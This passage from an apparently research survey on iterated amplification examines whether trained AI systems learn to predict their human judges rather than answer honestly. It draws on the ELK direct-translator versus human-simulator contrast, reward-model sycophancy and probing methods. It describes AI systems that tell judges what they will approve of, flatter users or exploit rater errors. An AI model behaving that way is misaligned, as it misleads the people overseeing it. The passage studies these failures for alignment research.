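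The 10,000 bits are an invented figure, and neural networks don't literally minimise this total. But an error rate of 0.5%, or 1 in 200, also looks high by another standard. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider how many errors training could tolerate if it already favoured honest answers. They think that if a system needs 10,000 examples to learn to answer honestly, it could tolerate error rates well below 1 in 10,000.

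### Errors that every copy makes

Amplification should lower the error rate, because the expert can ask copies of the answerer to redo a calculation or check the units. This works well for slips, but less well for mistakes that the copies learned from the expert.

Suppose 2.5 of the 3 percentage points are random slips, such as dropped minus signs. The other 0.5 points come from the expert's false belief that air passing over a wing must reach the back edge at the same time as air passing under it. (The air on top actually gets there first.) Like the copies that learned from the forgetful expert, her copies repeat their expert's mistake, so asking more copies only seems to confirm it.

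| | Expert alone | Expert with copies |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 2.5% | 0% |
| Errors from the shared belief | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Labels a correct system matches | 97% | 99.5% |
| Labels a judge-predicting system matches | 97.5% | 100% |

In this example, amplification removes five-sixths of the errors, but the advantage of predicting the judge remains half a percentage point. No system could have predicted the slips, so removing them doesn't reduce the advantage of modelling the expert. Removing them may even make the false belief easier to learn, since less noise hides the pattern.

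Splitting the question can sometimes expose a shared error. If the expert asks one copy only to calculate how long each stream of air takes, the answer may contradict her belief. But she still has to ask for that calculation and trust it over her belief. The idealised tree, HCH, has the same weakness, because it consists of copies of one person.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

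Even perfect labels wouldn't guarantee honest answers. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Paul Christiano considers training an AI on questions that people can answer reliably, in the hope that it will also answer harder ones honestly. He calls honest answering the intended policy. Under what he calls the instrumental policy, the AI instead gives whatever answers score well, for example by predicting what a person would say. Both policies can match every label in training, and they give different answers only on questions that people would get wrong.

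*Eliciting latent knowledge* makes the contrast more precise with the example of an AI that runs a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions about the vault and has access to the predictor's internal computations. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can tell from the video what happened.

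Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond's location and translates it into human terms. The human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, and the predictor represents the swap, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

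Another of Christiano's 2021 posts, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, gives a formula for what an idealised person would answer:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, ω is what the person observes, s is a possible state of the world as the person understands it, and O(s) is what she would observe in that state. She works out which states fit her observations and answers q based on those states. A human simulator computes something like this. The formula has no term for anything the AI knows but the person can't see.

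An IDA system for engineering might be asked whether a bridge will survive a storm. A direct translator would report the result of the system's own calculation. A human simulator models people in the strongest sense, because it would instead report what the expert and her copies would conclude from the design.

### Which one does training find?

If both reporters match all the labels, which one training produces depends on other features of the process, such as a tendency to find simple solutions. Simplicity seems at first to favour the direct translator. A human simulator has to contain the person's whole picture of the world and the way she reasons about it, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary that maps each human concept to its counterpart inside the predictor.

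But the dictionary's entries can get longer as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, even though the person doesn't become more complicated. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The people in their example see only the number of live cells in each large block and recognise objects by behaviour, such as moving diagonally. The predictor represents every cell. To translate, the reporter has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. A pattern of a million cells could take a million bits to store, while the rule that the object moves diagonally fits on one line.

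The argument from computation is similar. A human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning to answer even one question, while a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor represents 10¹³ facts, even a simple question may require checking a great many of them, while the person's reasoning about the training questions may take fairly little computation to reproduce. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample weaker than their others because they couldn't rule out a set of training questions hard enough to give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

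*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising reporters that rely on the predictor's last computations. The predictor has to represent the theft before it can forecast the video, so a direct translator could use earlier computations than a human simulator. But this fails if a thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft will happen, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

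The human simulator has a further advantage if the system already models people for some other purpose. It can reuse that model to predict the judges, whereas honest answering may require new machinery to put the system's knowledge into words. Christiano's post on the naive strategy raised two concerns, this one and predictable errors in the labels. He had tried to design a training method that avoids both, but didn't think he had succeeded. Hubinger's follow-up, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, identifies many more problems and patches some of them.

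None of this shows that training usually produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in every case, so they rejected an approach if they found one coherent situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that such a method exists. He also had the impression that many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect sufficiently capable models to generalise honestly. The counterexamples are little evidence against that view in typical cases, but they undermine the claim that honest answers are always simpler to learn.

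### Proposed remedies and their problems

*Eliciting latent knowledge* argues that the problem can remain even if amplification and debate work as intended, because they may not help people understand everything the system has learned. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If the predictor has learned something that the experts and their assistants couldn't discover with the same amount of computation, a reporter that simulates the assisted experts will still match every label.

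**Imitative generalisation** tries to close this gap by searching for changes to people's beliefs. For example, developers would search for a theory of airflow that lets a physicist predict wind-tunnel data as well as possible, instead of training a network on the data. The physicist would then use the theory to answer other questions about wings, and her answers would become the labels.

The objection is that the best theory for prediction may not contain any familiar concepts. It might forecast every pressure reading without having any part that corresponds to a wing. People could use it to predict more readings, but they would need a translator to answer questions about the things they care about, and training one raises the original problem again. Christiano had come to a similar view by the time he wrote about the naive strategy. He thought imitative generalisation would sometimes need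 neural networks to translate between the model's thinking and human language, which brings back many of the same difficulties.

A more modest remedy is to have the judge compare each answer with an alternative, and to penalise the system only if its answer is clearly worse. This removes the incentive to learn a judge's wording.

The method still penalises a correct answer when the judge is confidently wrong, as she is about the wing. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest training a second AI to point out how the judge might be mistaken. They think this should be relatively easy for a system that can predict both the truth and the judge's verdict. But this approach deliberately builds a model of the judge to prevent another from forming by accident. It also works only if the judge takes the criticism seriously enough to withhold her verdict.

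Developers could also look for patterns across many answers. Suppose that, under certain conditions, the predictor gives a 49% chance that the vault's AI will tamper with the camera, and an independent 1% chance that it will stop the thief. People see nothing special about these conditions and consider both outcomes equally unlikely. The diamond will then appear safe about half the time. The direct translator gives the predictor's probabilities, so it puts the chance that both events happen at about 0.5%.

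A human simulator answers as a person would who sees only that the diamond appears safe, so it treats tampering and successful defence as rival explanations. It gives each about a 25% chance overall and both together about 0.5%, whereas the joint chance would be about 6% if they were independent. Penalising such unexplained correlations would favour the direct translator. But a more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to look consistent, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy of this kind always exists, though they describe their argument as far from watertight.

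### Withholding information about people

Developers might prevent a system from predicting its judges by not teaching it about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that an AI trained in a virtual environment would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video.

Christiano examined this idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) and decided against it. A system with no information about people would have no human model to reuse, which would eliminate one of his concerns. But he thought some information would inevitably leak, for example through the objects people make. More seriously, the system might be able to infer how people picture the world from their answers to thousands of training questions alone.

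He was also uneasy about safety that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. For now, he preferred methods that would work even if the system had a good model of people and of its own training. He didn't dismiss the idea entirely, because his particular arguments for expecting trouble don't apply when the information is hidden. He could imagine returning to it if other approaches failed.

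It would also be hard to check whether the information had stayed hidden. One idea discussed under the post is to train an adversary to extract facts about people from the system's internal states, and to train the system until the adversary fails. This test shows little if the adversary already knows those facts, because it could state them without extracting them from the system. Mutual information avoids this problem by treating the hidden facts as variable, but developers can't rerun the whole training process in worlds where people are different.

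Other proposals would steer training away from the human simulator by testing how well the reporter predicts people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* object that a reporter could contain a scrambled human simulator, which does badly on those tests but still works for answering questions. Unscrambling it could be much harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so a bad score wouldn't show that the reporter was honest.

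### Models trained on human ratings

Language models provide some evidence about what happens in practice, because developers often train them on people's ratings. In the usual method, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers raters will prefer, so it is a human model by design. Developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

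This can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit. Suppose that, when two answers are otherwise equally good, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. In the standard reward model, the agreeing answer then scores ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 higher. In the ideal case, training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

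where β sets the strength of the penalty for changing. If the model originally agreed 20% of the time and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, and the model ends up agreeing 65% of the time.

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In another test, a user's suggestion of a wrong answer reduced one model's accuracy by up to 27%. But ratings aren't the only cause, because the researchers also found sycophancy in a model before it was trained on its reward model's scores.

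OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after release because the model flattered users excessively. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Small-scale tests had suggested that users liked the new version, although some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off. OpenAI made several changes at once, so its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

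Experiments help explain why such ratings reward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and trusted them more. Other experiments have found that training on human approval can make models better at convincing evaluators of wrong answers.

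But agreeing with a stated opinion takes very little modelling of people. If a user writes that the two streams of air must meet behind the wing, a model can agree by repeating the prompt. The expert in an IDA system normally doesn't attach her opinion to the question, so to reproduce her mistake about wings, X must have learned from earlier labels that she makes it. Most studies of sycophancy are therefore weak evidence about human simulators.

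*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because it tests whether models adapt to views they have to infer. The researchers collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and gave them to models as context. They measured overly affirmative answers separately from answers that reflected the user's own viewpoint. A stored profile of the user made overly affirmative answers considerably more common in some models, increasing them by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For one model, even synthetic conversations unrelated to the user increased them by 15%, which can't have come from knowing the user. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately from the conversations. The study tested finished assistants, so it doesn't show whether they learned to do this from human ratings or from their earlier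 training on text.

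## Starting from a model trained on human text

In the 2018 experiments, the answerer started from random behaviour, so it could learn about its expert only from the training loop. Today, an IDA system for open-ended questions would probably start from a language model, which has already learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing.

To predict writing well, a model has to predict writers, including their mistakes. Suppose 40% of the people who explain how a wing works repeat the myth that the air flowing above and below it must meet at the back edge at the same time, and the rest give the correct explanation. A model that gives an explanation probability p receives a penalty of −log₂ p bits when that explanation appears. Its average penalty is 0.97 bits if it gives the false explanation a 40% chance, but 1.77 bits if it gives it only a 5% chance because the explanation is wrong.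 Pretraining, the initial training on text, therefore favours a model that has learned how common the mistake is.

Let W₀ be the language model before IDA, L everything that IDA training feeds into it (questions, answers and scores), W the finished model, and P the facts about people. Then

I(W; P) ≤ I(W₀; P) + I(L; P | W₀)

The first term is zero when the starting weights are random, but large when the starting point is a language model. With a language model, the second term counts only what the expert's labels add to what the text already revealed. Such a model learns very little about people in general from a planner's preference for low fares.

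But the model may need far fewer labels to learn about her in particular. In the earlier example, judges mislabelled 3% of answers and describing their habits took 10,000 bits, so predicting the judges gave a shorter total description only above about 51,000 labels. If pretraining has already taught the model to distinguish a thousand kinds of judge, and the expert is one of them, picking out her kind takes about 10 bits, and the threshold falls to just over 50 labels. These numbers are invented, and a real expert may not match any kind the model has learned, but starting from a model trained on text could greatly reduce the number of extra bits needed to predict the judge.

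The formula gives only an upper limit. Training can also weaken what the model learned from text, or leave it unused.

### Language models in the training loop

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, and described their method as a specific form of iterated amplification. A fixed algorithm cut each book into chunks. The model summarised the chunks, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. Paid labellers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, and later chose the better of two model summaries. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used it to train the summariser further.

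The labeller plays the expert here, and the model helps her by summarising the parts, so she doesn't have to read the book. Labels from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much. She doesn't decide how to split the task, though, so the model can't learn from her how to split it. She also judges each summary only against the text it was made from, which may itself consist of summaries. Wu and colleagues left out the final distillation step, which would have trained a model to go straight from a book to its summary.

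Readers of the book gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than human ones. One error shows how pretraining can matter. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only part of the chapter and wrote that the request was for her hand in marriage. Wu and colleagues blame the missing context. The model presumably gave the phrase its usual meaning in human writing, which it is unlikely to have learned from the labellers.

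The labellers' comparisons carry much less information. Each reveals at most 1 bit, so the 10,000 comparisons in one of the experiments reveal at most 10,000 bits about what labellers prefer. Labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries was better, so a model had some room to learn individual tastes as well as shared ones.

More recent systems replace the human expert with the model itself. The AI company Deep Cogito announced in *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) that it trains its language models with IDA. According to its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), the model reasons at length before answering, and training then adjusts its parameters so that it can anticipate the result without the reasoning. The longer reasoning is the amplification step, like search in AlphaGo Zero. The company also trained its largest model on a signal about the reasoning itself, and it reports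 that this model's reasoning is 60% shorter than that of DeepSeek's R1. These are the company's own claims, and it doesn't say who or what produced the signal.

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes a loop whose feedback is easier to identify. A small language model, Qwen3 4B, attempts planning problems, a check selects the valid attempts, and the next generation trains on those attempts. The fifth generation did more than twice as well as the original model in every domain tested. Later generations built longer plans from the simple plans of earlier ones.

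| System | Who plays the expert | Who splits the task | What the feedback judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A labeller with the model's summaries of the parts | A fixed algorithm | Each summary, by human preference |
| Deep Cogito | The model, reasoning at length | The model | The answer and, for the largest model, the reasoning |
| *Iterative Deployment* | The previous generation of the model | The model | Whether the plan is valid |

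The methods in the last two rows don't require people to provide answers for the model to imitate. But a language model is partly an imitation of the people who wrote its training text, so training it on conclusions it has reasoned out resembles training it on the conclusions of imitated people. Developers start with something like the 2018 system's human predictor, H′, before they have collected any transcripts.

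Whether such a loop changes the human model depends on how it selects its training data. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that when a model trains repeatedly on its own unselected outputs, its parameters form a martingale, which means that each parameter's expected value after a step is its value before the step. A single run may drift, but the drift averages to zero across runs.

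Selecting training data with a validity check favours whichever method succeeds more often. Suppose a model attempts half of its planning puzzles by guessing what the puzzle's author had in mind, and the other half by working through the moves. The guesses are valid 30% of the time and the worked solutions 60%. After one round of selection, the ratio of guesses to worked solutions in the training data is 1 to 2. If those success rates stay the same, the ratio is 1 to 32 after five rounds, so only 3% of the attempts are guesses. The model might still be able to guess as well as before, but would do it less often. If guessing had been the more successful method, the same check would have reinforced it.

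### How well language models predict people

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on the choices of about 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments. They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants left out of its training data. They measured its performance by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the choices people made.

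| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models of particular experiments | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 0.58 | 56% |

The last column converts the scores into probabilities (for Centaur, e^−0.44 ≈ 0.64). Llama had not been trained specifically to predict experimental participants, yet it predicted them almost as well as models psychologists had designed for the purpose. Centaur also predicted people better than Llama did in a test of logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had left out of Centaur's fine-tuning data.

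In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned 14 smaller models on the same data. When they tested the models on new participants in familiar experiments, size hardly mattered, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models were clearly better, and only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on human choices taught the models a lot about the experiments they trained on, but much of what carried over to new experiments seems to come from pretraining. An IDA system might similarly learn its expert's habits in physics from her labels and get most of its general knowledge of people from text.

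There is some doubt about what Centaur learned. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested it on the four tasks where it best captured human behaviour. When they deleted everything except the participants' earlier choices, it still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, it did not follow the order and beat those models on all four. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a participant tends to repeat the last choice.

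Such patterns can't be the whole explanation, at least for the smaller models. Oh and Gobet kept the choices but replaced the details of what participants saw and what feedback they got with generic wording. The models then lost 75.7% of what they had gained from fine-tuning and performed below chance. Centaur itself also did worse in all of Liu and Ding's altered conditions than with the original text.

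Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. These are good objections to Centaur as a theory of cognition, but they matter less for IDA, because a system can predict which answer a judge will approve without human memory or reasoning. Still, if its predictions rest on shallow patterns, they are more likely to fail in situations unlike its training data.

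Theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else believes or wants, is a harder test. In one of Binz and colleagues' simulations, Centaur stood in for participants who predicted another player's moves in economic games. It was right 64% of the time when the other player was human, and 35% when it was an artificial agent with matched statistics. People had also predicted human players more accurately than artificial ones. This is evidence that Centaur imitates how people predict each other, but it doesn't show that Centaur can discover what a particular person thinks. In Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, o3 failed to do that with the bot.

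Descriptions of individuals also seem to help very little in predicting their choices. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gave language models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. This counts against the idea that a model could quickly identify what kind of person an expert is and predict her judgments from that. However, an IDA system would see her past judgments rather than a description of her, and Liu and Ding's results suggest that past choices alone can be quite informative.

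### What further training does to the human model

Language models usually go through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions or reasons through problems. Binz and colleagues found, using the choices of 208,021 participants, that post-training makes models worse at predicting people. Training to follow instructions worsened predictions by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and training to reason by 0.14. Both effects are small, but the gap between models before and after post-training has grown. In the Qwen family, the effect of instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the models before post-training kept getting better at predicting people.

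Reasoning was one of the two areas with the largest losses. The researchers suggest that a model learns people's biases and rules of thumb from text, and that training on correct answers then overwrites them. IDA on physics problems might also overwrite them, if the labels are correct.

Labels that reflect approval could have a more complicated effect. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each pairing a text predictor with a version trained further, usually on human preferences. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the text predictors were better at predicting human decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons. But the versions trained further were better by about four to one on games with a single round, and by about two to one on choices between lotteries.

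Shapira and colleagues think models trained on approved answers predict the behaviour people endorse instead of what they do. People who play a game once often act roughly as game theory recommends. Over many rounds, they retaliate, hold grudges and reward kindness more than these models predict.

This difference matters for IDA because an expert's labels record her considered judgments. Training on them could weaken a model's ability to predict how people behave while strengthening its ability to predict what they approve of. *Thoughts on Human Models* is particularly concerned with models of approval, so a lower score on psychological experiments would do little to address its argument.

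A lower score also doesn't show that the information is gone. When Shapira and colleagues told the models to predict what a human would do, the text predictors were still more accurate in 105 of 108 comparisons, so a simple request didn't restore the lost accuracy. But the researchers read off the probability of the next word without letting the models reason first, and a model might retain knowledge of people that this method doesn't bring out. Further training can also improve predictions of people if that is its purpose. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's fine-tuning improved its predictions on tasks outside its training data by 0.28 standard deviations.

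### Starting with less

The most thorough way to avoid starting with a model of humans is to train without human text. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold were both trained this way, but each for only one narrow task. A general system trained in a simulated world would have to learn language from somewhere before an expert could ask it about bridges.

A model trained only on scientific writing would still learn language, but its training data would also contain information about people, because scientists write for readers. Physics textbook writers warn students about the sign errors they tend to make, and researchers answer the objections they expect. Even in a bare derivation, the writer leaves out steps they think a reader can fill in. *Thoughts on Human Models* raises the related concern that developers may want an AI system to copy some human ways of thinking because they work well, and that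 these may carry information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

Another option is to train on ordinary text but remove documents on a chosen subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this for dangerous biology, with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. Its strong filter used a blocklist of terms and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in the final phase.

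Filters work best when the unwanted knowledge is rare and has its own vocabulary. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the documents it targets. If a laboratory technique appears in 200 documents, two get through, and a model may not learn the technique from them. If ten million documents show that people resent being lied to, 100,000 get through, which is more than enough for a model to learn it. Most of those ten million documents would also be about something else, such as a court case, a football transfer or a software bug, so a filter that caught them would remove much of what developers want the model to learn.

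Even changing the coverage of a narrower subject can reduce a model's performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed the amount and kind of text about AI that its models were trained on. Their average score on seven tests of knowledge and skills fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, which the researchers didn't consider a notable drop. Neither experiment tried to remove knowledge of people, so neither shows how doing so would affect performance.

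Developers could also train a model normally and then make it unlearn a subject. Circuit-breaking, a related technique, retrains a finished model so that its internal processing goes wrong when the subject comes up. *Deep Ignorance* applied it at six layers of the network, and got its best resistance to tampering by combining it with a second safeguard of this kind and the strong filter. These methods need examples of what the model should lose and what it should keep. For biology, developers can use instructions for growing a dangerous virus as examples of what to lose, and ordinary cell biology as examples of what to keep. Text about people is harder to divide because the same sentence is often an example of both. For instance, a model that broke down whenever a text mentioned what somebody wanted couldn't follow a request.

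IDA could also restore some of the information about people that filtering removed. Filtering reduces I(W₀; P), the first term in the formula, but a model that starts with less information about people has more to learn from the expert, so the second term can grow. For example, if a planner's answers favour bus stops with a roof, a model that had never read about people waiting in the rain could learn from the answers that people dislike it, while an ordinary language model would learn almost nothing new.

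## Measuring whether a trained system models humans

The formulas give only upper limits on what a model can learn about people, so researchers have to examine the trained model to find out how much it has learned. In the 2021 discussion, Garrabrant imagined such a model as a grey box, with some features that researchers can inspect, and asked whether it had mutual information with what people do. He didn't expect us to learn much more than that from transparency tools.

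The discussion raised two practical problems with the measure besides Hobson's point about conditioning on background facts. Garrabrant called it intractable, and agreed with another participant, Charlie Steiner, that it also needs an underlying distribution.

Mutual information depends on how often things occur together, which is a problem when there is only one finished model and one human species. Researchers can instead vary something smaller, such as which person judges an answer or which answers that person judges. They can then measure how well the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a text) predict the person's verdict. The result describes the judges and answers studied, and may not hold for people in general.

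Nobody has defined the "logical" version that Garrabrant wanted. It would also have to cover fixed facts such as the value of 384 × 19, presumably by treating that value as uncertain for anyone who hasn't worked it out.

Hobson thought ordinary mutual information was good enough, because a lot of random noise went into human psychology, so facts about people could have been different. He suggested computable approximations, and Garrabrant replied that someone would still have to specify which ones. Garrabrant compared the problem to preventing racial bias in credit scoring, where developers can check whether a second network can infer an applicant's race from the last layer of the scoring network, and train the scoring network until it can't. He wanted a much better version of this method that targets thinking about humans instead of race.

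### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define a measure that counts only the information an observer with limited abilities could extract, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the sender's plans because unlimited computation would break the code, but are almost useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

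To calculate usable information, researchers choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear ones. Let R be the model's activations and Y the judge's verdict on an answer. The researchers find the predictor in V that does best without R and the one that does best with it, and compare their average penalties:

H_V(Y) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y)

H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | R)

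I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Suppose a judge accepts half the answers she sees. Without the activations R, her verdict has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the best linear predictor using R always gives one verdict a 90% chance, and that verdict is correct 90% of the time, its average penalty is 0.47 bits. The activations therefore contain 0.53 bits of usable information about her verdict.

If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V is a simpler family, researchers can estimate the result from samples, and quadrupling the number of samples typically halves the bound on the error. Ordinary mutual information is much harder to estimate for something as large as a network's activations. One common estimator can't return more than the logarithm of its batch size, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024.

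Usable information is also a step towards a logical version. A linear predictor can't multiply, so its predictions of a product remain uncertain even though the product is fixed. But the result depends on the choice of V, and there is no single correct choice.

Computation can create usable information, as decryption does, so the data processing inequality doesn't apply to usable information. An answerer can therefore contain more usable information about its expert than its training labels did. The expert's habits may be spread over 50,000 labels in a way that no linear predictor would detect, and training may encode them in a few activations, where a linear predictor can recover them.

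This measure detects whether a system carries information about people, but it can miss some of that information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding may contain a lot of total information but little that a simple predictor can use. The measure can also make a system seem to model people when it doesn't. For example, if a judge is right 97% of the time, a system that models only physics will predict her verdicts very well.

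### Probes and their controls

Researchers estimate usable information by training a probe on the activations. But a powerful probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its success provides little evidence about the network.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to label words by part of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. In a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

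| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network is slightly more accurate, but it learns random labels almost as well, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means we can't tell whether the probe relied on spurious features. It doesn't show that the information is absent.

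Testing a probe on random labels can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite. If a network's activations make each word easy to identify, they also make random labels easier to memorise, which breaks the test's assumption that activations can't help with such labels.

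A control task can't separate knowledge of the judge from knowledge of physics. Conditional probing can, at least in principle. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on background information B alone and another on B together with the activations. The difference in their performance estimates

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

which is close to what Hobson asked for. If B is the correct answer, the activations get credit only for what they add about the judge.

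Suppose the judge misjudges 3% of all solutions, equally often in each direction, and accepts half overall. One layer of the network contains her verdicts on that 3% and nothing else. The correct answer alone provides 0.81 bits about her verdicts and the layer alone provides 0.03. Subtracting the first from the second gives −0.78, which wrongly suggests that the layer adds nothing. Conditional probing gives 0.19 bits, which is all the uncertainty about her verdicts that remains once the correct answer is known.

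Conditioning also made a difference in a real network. Hewitt and colleagues compared how much information about parts of speech two layers of ELMo add to what its input layer provides. The two layers differed by 0.04 bits under simple subtraction and by 0.02 bits under conditional probing.

Conditional probing comes closer to detecting whether a system can predict people, because it credits the activations only for predicting where the judge departs from the correct answer. But if the baseline B omits some relevant physics, the probe will count that physics as information about the judge.

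The test also can't distinguish a network that represents the judge's mistake from one that makes the same mistake. The answerer trained by the forgetful expert returns box 27 when the correct answer is 14, so its activations predict the expert's wrong answer perfectly, though they may contain no information about the correct one. Researchers could therefore add a probe for the correct answer, with the judge's answer as B. If both probes succeed, the network represents the judge's answer separately from the correct one.

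### Removing the information, or changing the judge

A network may contain a prediction of the judge without using it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

Suppose a physics system matches all of its judge's labels, including the 3% that are wrong, and researchers erase from its activations whatever predicts her mistakes. If the system then answers every question correctly, and so matches only 97% of her labels, it had been using information about her mistakes to override answers it could otherwise get right. If it can no longer do physics, the erasure probably also removed information it needs for physics. If nothing changes, the system may not have been using the information about her mistakes, or the erasure may have missed a copy in another form. Removing an equally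 large random part of the activations, for comparison, helps to rule out general damage as the cause of any change.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something close to such a test. It studies models that adjust their recommendations to demographic cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa. Suppressing the internal signal that tracks these adjustments worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics. That instruction occasionally increased stereotyping. With the signal suppressed, the models largely kept their general reasoning ability, so they apparently used the information in it for recommendations but needed little of it to reason.

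Researchers can test behaviour without access to activations by keeping the question fixed and changing facts about the judge. For example, they could ask how a wing produces lift, describing the judge first as an aerodynamicist and then as a teacher who learned the subject from an old textbook. If the system gives only the teacher the myth that air takes equal time to pass over and under the wing, it is using a prediction about the judge to choose its output. A change in vocabulary is weaker evidence, since a good explanation suits its reader. Stating the judge's opinion outright would weaken the test, because the system could repeat it.

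This test could easily miss an IDA system's model of its expert. If the same person judged all of its training, the system might predict her by default, whatever the prompt says about the marker. To detect this, researchers would have to train several copies of the system, each with a different expert, and compare the copies' answers.

### What language models represent about their users

Most measurements so far concern a chatbot's users, not the people who judged it during training. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-source chatbot, internally represents users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had language models generate 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned trait, then trained linear probes to predict that trait from the chatbot's internal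 activations.

They trained one set of probes on activations at the end of an added sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and another set on activations at the end of the user's last message. They then pushed the chatbot's activations in the direction each probe had learned. For each trait, they asked the chatbot 30 questions under two opposite settings, such as high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 then had to match each answer to its setting, which guessing would get right about half the time.

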